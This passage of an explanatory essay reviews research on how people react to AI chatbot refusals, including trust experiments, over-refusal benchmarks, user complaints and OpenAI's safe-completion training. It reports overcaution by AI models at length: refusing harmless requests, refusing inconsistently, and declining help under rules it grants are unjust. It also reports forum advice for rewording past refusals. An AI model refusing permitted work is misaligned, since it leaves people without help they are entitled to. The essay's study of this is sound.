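Nahar and colleagues varied how often a system refused. In February 2026, they showed 599 people in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, such as what happens if you swallow gum. The answers seemed to come live from an AI, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them in advance. One group got nine correct answers and nine false ones, which the models had made by changing an important detail in a correct answer. In the other four groups, the system refused to answer two or four questions, and half of its remaining answers were false. Two of these groups got refusals with no explanation, such as "I'm unable to answer that question." The other two also got a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

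Participants rated their satisfaction with every response and the accuracy of every answer. At the end, they rated the system on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again. The researchers averaged these items into one overall rating. Participants also rated how they felt about AI refusals in general. All scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Group | Satisfaction with correct answers | Satisfaction with false answers | Satisfaction with refusals | Overall rating of the system | Negative view of AI refusals |
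|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 | 3.22 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 | 2.92 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 | 3.02 |

People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and far less with refusals. They rated correct answers as more accurate than false ones, at about 3.9 versus 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer even a wrong answer to a refusal, and warn that chatbots trained on such ratings could learn to guess.

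However, 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the false answers might be true. Preferring a doubtful answer to none is less strange than preferring one you know is false. Either way, the result fits the simple explanation that people want answers.

### Why explanations stopped helping

When the system refused only two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant increase. Even the rare, explained refusals scored about a point lower than false answers.

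Repeated wording, rather than the number of refusals, may have made the difference. People who met two explained refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while those who met four saw each reason twice in practically the same words. A reason may sound sincere the first time and like a stock phrase the second. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that refusals repeated word for word led to an "interactional dead end", in which users either escalated or stopped talking to the chatbot. An experiment with four refusals and four different reasons could separate the effect of frequency from that of repeated wording.

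When refusals came without a reason, people were equally dissatisfied whether they received two or four. Ratings were already close to the lowest possible score, so four refusals could hardly have lowered them further, but the ratings could have been higher if people had begun to mind refusals less. That they were not higher is slight evidence against habituation in the strict psychological sense, though four refusals in one short session are a very weak test of it.

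### How people rated the whole system

The reported averages imply that four unexplained refusals lowered people's average satisfaction across all 18 responses from about 3.4 to 2.9. The overall rating of the system fell much less, from 3.35 to 3.21, and did not differ significantly between the five groups. On average, the systems that refused scored 0.09 points below the one that never did. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 points lower to 0.10 points higher, so refusals may have hurt the overall rating a little, but not a lot.

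This is only indirect evidence about trust, because just three of the 13 items (trustworthy, believable and reliable) concerned it, and the researchers don't report those items separately for each group. People who rated one item highly tended to rate the rest highly, which suggests that the score mostly reflects a general impression.

Refusals also made no significant difference to how accurate participants thought the system's other answers were. Nahar and colleagues had considered that an occasional refusal might make a system seem careful and its answers more believable. Participants were arguably right not to believe the answers more, because half were false in every group, so the refusals weren't a sign of a careful system.

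Participants showed no sign of finding the system's other answers less credible, which matters more for the fourth premise. Someone who takes a refusal as evidence that the system is broken has good reason to doubt its other answers.

The design may have made refusals look less harmful than they usually are. On average, four refusals withheld two false answers and two correct ones. A chatbot that is usually right would mostly withhold correct answers, and its overall rating might suffer more. Still, an earlier study of a different kind of system had a similar result. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found that people considered a system that declined to label uncertain cases just as competent and trustworthy as one that labeled everything.

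### Refusal as a sign of failure

At the end of the session, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I see it as a sign of failure when AI systems refuse to answer." This is the nearest available measure of whether people see a refusal as a malfunction. The average was 2.99, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and the answers varied widely, which suggests that this view is neither rare nor the usual one.

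The wording is loose, however, because a person may call it a failure when a sound system can't help them. People who agreed with the statement also tended to say that refusals frustrated them, made them feel disengaged and led them to question the system's reliability. The fourth premise predicts this pattern, but annoyed people may simply agree with any complaint.

The researchers averaged this item with five other complaints to get the table's score for negative views of refusals. People who had seen explained refusals scored 0.33 points lower than those who had seen unexplained ones, and the difference was about the same for two refusals as for four. Explanations therefore seem to have improved people's opinion of refusals in general, even when they did little for satisfaction with each one. This gives some support to the fifth premise, about design. The support would be stronger if the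 researchers had reported the "sign of failure" item separately, since explanations may have reduced frustration without changing what people thought had happened.

Three further items presented refusals favorably, for example as more ethical than risking false information. The paper labels these as reverse-coded but doesn't make clear whether a higher printed average means more agreement or less, so readers can't tell from the averages how many people agreed. Answers to these items had almost no relationship with answers to the six complaints, so whether people approved of refusals in principle apparently had little bearing on how much refusals annoyed them.

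The experiment also measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People who score high on it agree with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Those one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did, while people with an average or low need for closure showed no clear preference. Among people with a high need for closure, explanations made views of refusals 0.53 points less negative, and frequent refusals made them 0.38 points more negative. Neither made a significant difference to people with a low need.

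Some of the resistance to refusals may therefore come from personality. People who dislike uncertainty would presumably dislike "I'm unable to answer that question" whether or not they had spent years using Alexa. The researchers didn't ask about voice assistants, so the experiment can't show whether habit adds to the resistance. People with a high need for closure were also worse at distinguishing correct answers from false ones, so a chatbot that guesses to please them would mislead the users least able to notice.

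All the refusals in this experiment were epistemic, and participants were never told that a question was improper. A shop owner who asks for a fake review and is told it would deceive customers may react quite differently. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and couldn't reword them or argue.

The median session lasted under 17 minutes, and the refusals came in random order. The reported results are averages over all of a person's refusals, so they can't show whether the fourth bothered people less than the first. If the software recorded the order, someone could still make that comparison, and the random order would make it fair.

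### An adviser that sometimes keeps quiet

Trust shows more clearly in what people do with a system's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw what an AI recommended and could then change their minds. Some had an AI that always gave advice. The researchers told the others that their AI would advise only when it judged its input to be useful, and on two of the middle tasks it displayed "No advice available." Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. On the last two tasks everyone got advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

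The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, those with the selective AI took its advice 53 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower with the selective AI (68 percent versus 73 percent), a difference that may be due to chance.

The selective AI's silence seems to have kept self-rated experts from tiring of the AI, though it didn't make them more confident in its recommendations. When their first choice was poor, experts who got constant advice became less likely to accept a correction as the tasks went on (from 57 to 41 percent), while acceptance held steady with the selective AI. Experts with the selective AI also reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the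 effect.

People can evidently tire of an assistant that always responds, at least when they think they know the subject. This is a kind of habituation to advice rather than to compliance, and it made occasional silence an advantage. But the AI's silence was a mild form of refusal. Participants had already made a choice and hadn't asked for help, and they knew in advance that the AI would sometimes have nothing to say, unlike a shop owner who wants a review and has no warning that the assistant might refuse.

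### Faults and decisions

The fourth premise implies that people forgive a decision more readily than a fault. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. In their study, 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a robot or a human soldier, through simulated military missions. The partner was supposed to steer them around explosives, but one went off just ahead of them. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In another, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

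Students rated the partner's ability, its concern for them (benevolence) and its integrity on five-point scales. All three ratings started near 4 and fell sharply after the explosion. Ability recovered both when the partner blamed its sensor and when it said it had made a choice. The other two ratings recovered only when it blamed its sensor, with benevolence rising from 3.1 to 3.8 and integrity from 3.0 to 3.8. When it said it had made a choice, integrity barely moved and benevolence fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7.

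In this experiment, people forgave a malfunction more easily than a decision, contrary to the premise. The result matches the votes on Chatbot Arena, where ethical refusals did worse than technical ones, and the reaction of the user who found comfort in Replika's "still learning". But the partner had put the students in danger to save time, and a chatbot that declines to write a review endangers no one. The decisions are more alike in that both put something else ahead of the user. A shop owner may conclude that the chatbot cares more about strangers than about the shop, as the students apparently concluded that their partner cared more about the mission than about them.

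The students' ratings also didn't depend on whether the partner was a robot or a human. If people expected obedience from machines in particular, a robot that put its own judgment first should have lost more trust than a soldier who did the same. But with only 22 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

In *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. It was available again thirty seconds later.

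Trust fell by nearly half right after the robot refused, whether or not it gave a reason. The score dropped from 8.1 to 4.3 out of 10 without a reason and from 8.0 to 4.7 with one. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.2 among players who had heard only "I'm busy" and to 7.9 among those who had heard the reason. If the researchers had measured trust only right after the refusal, they would have concluded that the explanation made little difference.

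However, the evidence for the explanation comes only from that one repeated question. On a longer trust questionnaire given before and after the game, the two groups' scores fell by almost the same amount (6.4 and 5.8 points). The robot's later help also contributed to the result. Players could see that it had only postponed its help, whereas a chatbot that refuses to write a fake review will keep refusing.

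People can lose trust in a system even when it is honest about its limits. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a driving experiment by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants, whose trust fell both when the automation malfunctioned and when it issued a takeover request. A takeover request resembles a technical refusal because it signals that the driver will have to do the job.

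Users see every refusal but may never notice a wrong answer, which gives wrong answers an advantage in keeping users' trust. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback found a model that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. Users may therefore come to trust a chatbot that guesses over one that says it doesn't know, even if they aren't used to compliant assistants.

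### Early and late failures

Research on errors also suggests that a long record of good service might protect a system. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong either early or late in the series. Trust fell after errors at either point and soon recovered, but people relied less on the advice only after early errors. Kahr and colleagues think people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

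If refusals work the same way, years of compliance should make a first refusal easier to forgive, which is the opposite of the habituation claim. A shop owner whose chatbot has been useful for two years would treat the refusal as an exception. Both effects could also occur together, making the owner more surprised by the refusal but more willing to overlook it. Webb and colleagues' players had a short period of good service before the robot declined, and their trust still fell sharply. The study had no group with an earlier refusal, so it can't show whether the good service reduced the loss of trust.

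The findings on timing are also inconsistent. In a student study whose abstract the Berlin University Alliance published, people rated a system as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but relied on it equally either way. This may be because an early error leaves more time for trust to recover before the final questionnaire.

Studies more consistently find that trust recovers. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Their trust dropped immediately and then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later. Showing confidence scores, explaining the model's capabilities or taking user feedback made no difference.

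Every participant got one of these three remedies, so the study couldn't show whether any of them was better than no remedy. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* did include that comparison. In that study, people built LEGO cars with a chatbot's guidance, and trust was higher when the chatbot admitted its mistakes than when it didn't try to repair trust.

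*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confident but wrong predictions lowered trust over many later interactions. An assistant that refuses because it lacks knowledge doesn't mislead anyone, so trust may recover more easily after a refusal of this kind.

The closest evidence of people getting used to failure comes from *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of a robot that helps with bathing. Trust fell when the robot began to make mistakes, then returned almost to its starting level although the mistakes continued. The researchers couldn't say why, but suggested that people may not have considered the errors serious. If refusals followed the same pattern, people would eventually stop minding them. But a clumsy robot still gives users the help they wanted, and a chatbot that keeps refusing their requests doesn't.

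### Weeks with a chatbot

These experiments lasted minutes, or an hour at most, and habits take longer to form. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research that recommends at least four weeks to detect changes that speed up, slow down or reverse. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have followed chatbot users for days or weeks, but they measured outcomes such as closeness, loneliness and exercise. None is known to have varied how often the chatbot refused.

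Studies show that people's opinions of a chatbot shift with use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots tailored their advice to the person, but repeated exposure had more effect than tailoring on how competent and useful people found the chatbots and how close they felt to them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed users of an exercise-coaching chatbot for six weeks and found that their opinions of it improved modestly. However, eighteen participants dropped out, and if they were the ones who liked it least, opinions would appear to improve even if nobody changed their mind. Heyselaar, by contrast, described an earlier chatbot that people liked less with each conversation.

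Surveys have the same problem with cause and effect. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who often used ChatGPT trusted it more than those who rarely used it. Using ChatGPT may build trust, or people who come to distrust it, perhaps after a few refusals, may stop using it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closest to testing the habituation claim. Over three weeks, participants had 12 conversations with an AI about something unwise they had done or were considering, and the researchers compared the effects of sycophantic and other responses. A thirteenth conversation in which the AI refused a request on principle would have shown whether three weeks of agreement make a refusal harder to accept.

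The students' ChatGPT histories that Ammari and colleagues analyzed are still the best record of people encountering refusals over months. The link the researchers found between stated limitations and longer use may not be evidence of tolerance, because students who stayed longer also had more time to run into limitations.

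## Complaints about overcautious models and how developers responded

People who take a refusal for a malfunction are sometimes right, because chatbots do turn down harmless requests by mistake. Someone who has seen several such mistakes has good reason to suspect another, whether or not they have spent years using Alexa. If this explains much of the resistance to refusals, the mistakes must be common enough for users to learn from them, and most complaints should be about requests the chatbot misjudged rather than about a machine refusing at all.

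### Killing a Python process

The standard example of over-refusal is a chatbot that won't explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because it reacts to the word alone. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this problem with 250 safe questions written by hand. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 similar but unsafe questions, such as how to kill a person, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

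Llama 2, which Meta had released with cautious standing instructions, fully refused 38 percent of the safe test questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. It wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. Asked how to kill time at the airport, it said that it couldn't promote harmful or illegal activities, then listed ways to pass the time. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 percent, mostly questions such as one asking for James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting too strongly to particular words.

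Meta dropped the standing instructions after this and other criticism. Without them, Llama 2 fully refused 14 percent of the safe questions, but it did so inconsistently. It explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Anyone who got both replies could reasonably conclude that the product was faulty.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the method to produce 80,000 prompts. They had one model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. To illustrate the problem, the researchers borrowed an example from OpenAI in which a small-store owner asks which common shoplifting methods to look out for. A chatbot that refused would be treating the owner, a likely victim of theft, as a thief.

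Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in late 2023, refused 73 percent of the 80,000 harmless prompts, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49 percent. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues compared, those that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Developers had evidently achieved much of their models' safety by making them refuse more prompts in general, including harmless ones.

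These rates don't describe everyday use. Cui and colleagues wrote prompts to provoke refusals because a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few. A person who used Claude 2.1 for recipes and emails may seldom have had requests refused, while one who wrote crime fiction could have had them refused all the time.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Newer models do far better on the original test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public tests. The table shows the share of harmless prompts the models refused on three of those tests. The middle column uses the hardest thousand or so prompts from OR-Bench. FalseReject is a newer set of questions that look harmful but aren't.

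| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench (hard prompts) | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

Developers have had three years to train their models on questions like those in XSTest, so the low rates in the first column may partly result from such training. The hard prompts from OR-Bench, by contrast, overstate how often models refuse harmless requests, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that at least three leading models of the time had refused.

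The table also leaves out requests that never reached the model. Anthropic screens requests to Opus 5 with a classifier, a separate program that checks for signs of misuse. The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Across all 7,664 prompts, including harmful ones, it accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. Jordan found few or no such blocks for the other five models.

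People can easily mistake a classifier's block for a fault. The model can explain why it won't write a fake review, but a screening program that stops the request first gives no explanation. In Li and colleagues' test, a safety filter stopped 2 percent of the harmful requests, and the researchers got an error message instead of a reply, which they describe as in some ways the barest refusal possible. People who use a chatbot through an app may see a friendlier notice.

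The developers' own figures are much lower. In September 2026, Anthropic published test results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that comes with a new model). The test used harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 percent of them, Opus 5 refused 0.47 percent and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54 percent. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the figures leave out any mistakes those safeguards' classifiers would have made. They are a fair measure of the models but probably understate how often users' harmless requests are refused.

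Over-refusal is also concentrated in particular subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, and three models refused more than half of those written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the legitimate prompts but only 51.9 percent of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not increase with risk. Across all the prompts, including dangerous ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.6 percent for models such as DeepSeek V3.2 to 94.9 percent for Kimi K2.6. A biologist who switches between chatbots could easily conclude that one of them is defective.

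### What a well-meaning user sees

Even an accurate chatbot can give people a poor impression of its refusals. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 2 percent of them harmful, and refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would refuse 190 harmful requests and 98 harmless ones, so about a third of its refusals would be mistakes.

| | Requests | Refused |
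|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 190 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

The chatbot judges 99 percent of the harmless requests correctly, yet 98 of its 288 refusals, about a third, are mistakes. Harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken refusals.

A well-meaning user doesn't see the 190 correct refusals, because they go to other people. If the user sends 1,000 harmless requests in a year, the chatbot will refuse about ten, and all ten refusals will be mistakes. By the same rule of thumb that applied to Alexa's errors, 1 / (number of cases + 2), the chance that the next refusal is correct is 1 in 12. The user can soundly infer that it is a malfunction just from knowing that the earlier requests were harmless, without believing that machines should obey.

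The user also knows why they are asking, and the chatbot doesn't. A developer may reasonably accept a refusal rate of 1 percent to stop 190 harmful requests, while the user sees only the policy's errors, and both can be right given the evidence they have.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the invented numbers are plausible. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 99.5 percent of harmful test requests, and Sonnet 5 with 99.2 percent. If 2 percent of requests were harmful, about 14 percent of Fable 5.1's refusals and 43 percent of Sonnet 5's would be mistakes. The real shares could be lower, because the harmless test requests all touched on sensitive subjects, or higher, because classifiers add further mistakes.

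As models improve, well-meaning users meet fewer refusals, but each one they meet is still a mistake. If the chatbot in the example refused only 0.1 percent of harmless requests, mistakes would fall to about 5 percent of all its refusals, and a well-meaning user would meet one refusal a year instead of ten. A single refusal gives people little to learn from, so they should become less likely to see refusals as malfunctions, except for people such as biologists and crime writers whose work keeps setting off the safeguards.

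The inference can also mislead people. The shop owner who wants a fake review may have had ten harmless requests refused, including the question about shoplifting. The owner sees nothing wrong with fake reviews and will take the eleventh refusal for another mistake, even though this one is justified. Over-refusal therefore makes justified refusals harder to accept, because people correctly remember the earlier errors.

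A mistaken refusal is both a fault and a decision, whereas the third premise treats these as alternatives. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a Python process is applying a rule about violence to the wrong case. It is like a smoke alarm that goes off because of burnt toast, which is working as designed even though there is no fire.

### When the rule is the problem

Some refusals are objectionable even when the chatbot has understood the request. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies requests for help in breaking rules that arguably don't deserve compliance, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. XSTest and OR-Bench can't detect this problem, because they count a refusal as mistaken only if the request was safe, and these requests do involve breaking a rule.

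The researchers distinguished four reasons why a rule might not bind someone. The authority behind it may be illegitimate, the rule itself may be unjust or absurd, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the person may have a good reason for an exception. They combined these reasons with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to homeowners' associations and landlords. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote informal requests for help, and automated checks removed those where a reasonable person could defend the rule or where the user proposed something objectionable regardless of the rule, such as forgery. This left 1,290 cases, including some with good rules for comparison.

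Pattison and colleagues tested 18 configurations of current models and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies, with the models' identities hidden. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get around a bad rule, including requests that posed no separate danger. They engaged with the reason the rule was defective in 57.5 percent of cases, but this often did not change whether they helped.

These results don't fit the idea that users mistake refusals for malfunctions. A tenant who is told that the landlord's rule does seem unfair, but that the chatbot still won't help get around it, knows the chatbot has decided to refuse and objects to that decision. Explaining the refusal more clearly, as the fifth premise recommends, might only make the disagreement more obvious.

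The 75.4 percent probably overstates how often the models were wrong. The judge counted a reply as helpful only if it contained practical advice on getting around the rule, so advice to appeal or see a lawyer would not have counted. The researchers also made each injustice obvious from the request, but real tenants may leave out facts that favor the landlord, and a chatbot can't check their accounts.

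Other refusals seem to follow governments' restrictions on speech. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The board asked ten commercial models, on behalf of a user in Australia, for material such as critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more likely to criticize the authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude wrote pamphlets against President Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king.

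The board couldn't determine the cause but suggested that models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies may have weighed their legal risks. Whatever the cause, someone in Brisbane planning a protest gets less help because of a law that doesn't apply there.

Some refusals are unjustified, and people are right not to accept them. This is a serious objection to treating resistance to refusals as a bad habit. If years of using compliant assistants made people quicker to object to unjustified refusals, the habit would benefit them. Studies of acceptance would be more useful if they separated justified refusals from unjustified ones, since a rise in acceptance of both is not clearly an improvement.

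### What people complain about

Public complaints show how people interpret refusals when unprompted by researchers. In *'I cannot complete this request' is getting ridiculous*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that during a conversation about the Dunning-Kruger effect (the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves), ChatGPT would suddenly refuse to continue a text it had been writing without trouble. Asking "Why?" could make it carry on, which the user took as a sign that it had no real reason to refuse.

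Others in the thread treated such refusals as a defect to work around. One reply recommended standing instructions that told ChatGPT to write "Certainly!" instead of "I'm sorry", and another suggested that unhelpful replies shouldn't count toward a user's quota. But one participant suspected that OpenAI was using a separate moderation layer, so even in what looks like a typical complaint about malfunctions, people recognized that a company had made choices.

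The complaints about Claude in 2026 are similarly mixed. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, described asking Sonnet 5 to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude declined, and still declined after Grush explained that the story was fiction. Grush then sent the same prompts in a new conversation, and the same model complied without comment.

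Grush interpreted the episode in all three of the ways people interpret refusals. Grush called the inconsistency "the real problem", which is a complaint about a fault, and thought Claude was too invested in "policing its users' questions", which is a complaint about being judged. Grush also suspected that Anthropic had tightened its guardrails to satisfy the US government, which had accused an earlier model of being a security risk. That is a complaint about a company's decision, though it is only Grush's guess. Grush had found it acceptable when Claude hesitated, heard the explanation and then did a slightly modified version of the task, and nothing in the article suggests an expectation of obedience.

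Inconsistent refusals are a known weakness of chatbots, which generate their words partly at random. Jordan took the prompts outside the harmful group that each model had refused once and sent them to that model four more times. The share that drew a mixture of refusals and other replies ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People who reword a request or start again after a refusal therefore sometimes succeed, which teaches them to treat the next refusal as a glitch rather than a matter of principle.

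Anthropic's own reports are consistent with some of Grush's experience. Sonnet 5 had the highest over-refusal rate on claude.ai of the four models in the results Anthropic published in September. In the model's June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation. The company presented this as an improvement in handling harmful requests, but a novelist with a harmless purpose might well find it preachy. But Grush had noticed the change before Sonnet 5 came out, and had also had trouble with two older models.

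Gemini users made similar complaints a few weeks later. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected reports that the Gemini app began blocking harmless fiction after an update in late August. Users wrote that it cut off replies halfway and sometimes suggested a crisis line after a mention of blood. When one user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, the app treated the question as a possible security risk. The app's Google Play Store rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

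This account is weak evidence because it is anonymous and mostly second-hand, and it gives two different dates for a test report it relies on. Something else in the update may also have led people to lower their ratings. Still, the filter's handling of the Markdown question is about as clear a mistake as a safety filter can make, and it would be accurate to call it a malfunction.

The complaints about Claude and Gemini both came from people who were used to the chatbot doing something and found that it had stopped. Grush compared the new Claude with the old one, and Gemini's users compared the app before and after an update. This fits the claim that habituation shifts what people expect, but these users had formed their expectations within months from the chatbot itself, and nobody in these accounts mentions Siri or Alexa. We would also expect the same complaints if the products had simply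 got worse.

### How common refusals are among complaints

Complaints exaggerate how often chatbots refuse, because people rarely post about requests that went smoothly. In a 168-vote poll in Grush's article, 36 percent said that Claude had become far too preachy and pushed back too hard, 14 percent had run into a problem only once or twice, and 39 percent reported no problems. The 39 percent is striking because the respondents had chosen to open an article about Claude getting worse.

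Ammari and colleagues, citing a 2024 catalogue of user dissatisfaction by Kim and colleagues, list obstructive refusals alongside misunderstandings, vague or unoriginal content, factual errors, contradictions and sycophancy. The list shows that refusals are a recognized annoyance, but not what share of complaints they make up.

*WildFeedback* (2024) used an AI model to find and classify signs of dissatisfaction in real conversations with ChatGPT. Factual errors were a frequent cause. Insufficient detail accounted for 5.54 percent of the cases and "No Engagement" for 0.24 percent. A refusal could fall under either heading or under another, such as negative feedback, so neither figure is a rate for refusals.

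*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users of chat assistants what frustrated them and received 170 written answers. They most often mentioned made-up facts and censorship, ahead of complaints such as slow responses, which 8.2 percent mentioned. Most of the censorship complaints were about ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers caution that their counts show which problems came to mind, not how common each problem is.

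Both studies could be right. Refusals may be rare in daily use but memorable, so they seldom appear in conversation logs but come to mind easily when someone asks about frustrations. Censorship implies a deliberate act, so if respondents used the word themselves, they apparently saw the refusals as decisions and rejected them. But the researchers may have chosen the word to label the theme, and the answers grouped under it could include people who wrote that the chatbot had failed.

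### Safe completions

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its previous models had often refused unnecessarily. Cui and colleagues found that newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. Reducing mistaken refusals gives users less reason to see a refusal as a malfunction, but it doesn't show them which of the remaining refusals are deliberate.

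OpenAI changed how its models refuse requests with GPT-5, using a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The company had trained earlier models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse outright, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a firework charge, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a blunter request for the same details.

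The new method judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose among three responses. It can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous detail (a safe completion), or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for its helpfulness and the other for its safety, and the training multiplies the scores:

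reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a shop owner asks how thieves disable security tags, and the model's reward is the reply's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. With invented scores, step-by-step instructions might get 1 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. "I can't help with that" might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of the tags' weak points and how to protect them might get 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other, so the model learns to give the overview.

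Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways, and also compared two small models that differed only in their safety training. On requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points. When outside reviewers compared replies to requests about illegal behavior, they found GPT-5's more helpful 56 percent of the time and o3's 32 percent of the time. Of the two small models, they found the one trained with the new method more helpful 53 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, with similar ratings for safety, so the training itself probably accounts for much of the improvement.

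The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a point on a four-point scale, was for requests with a clearly harmful purpose. This gain is less impressive because the scoring guide automatically gave an outright refusal the lowest score, so almost any other response would have scored higher, whether or not the person wanted it. The outside reviewers were also judging responses to other people's requests, and people tend to be less forgiving when they are refused themselves.

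The third option, declining with a reason, tells the user that the model has withheld something. In the published example, GPT-5 answered the neutral question about fireworks by saying that it couldn't give detailed instructions, explaining why, and listing what it could do instead. But a safe completion is defined only as general guidance within the limits, so the model doesn't have to mention what it left out. The helpfulness score rewards open, well-reasoned refusals, though a vague answer that seems useful could also score well. A safe completion that doesn't mention the omission is the same as partial compliance, which people tolerated in experiments, perhaps because they didn't recognize it as a refusal.

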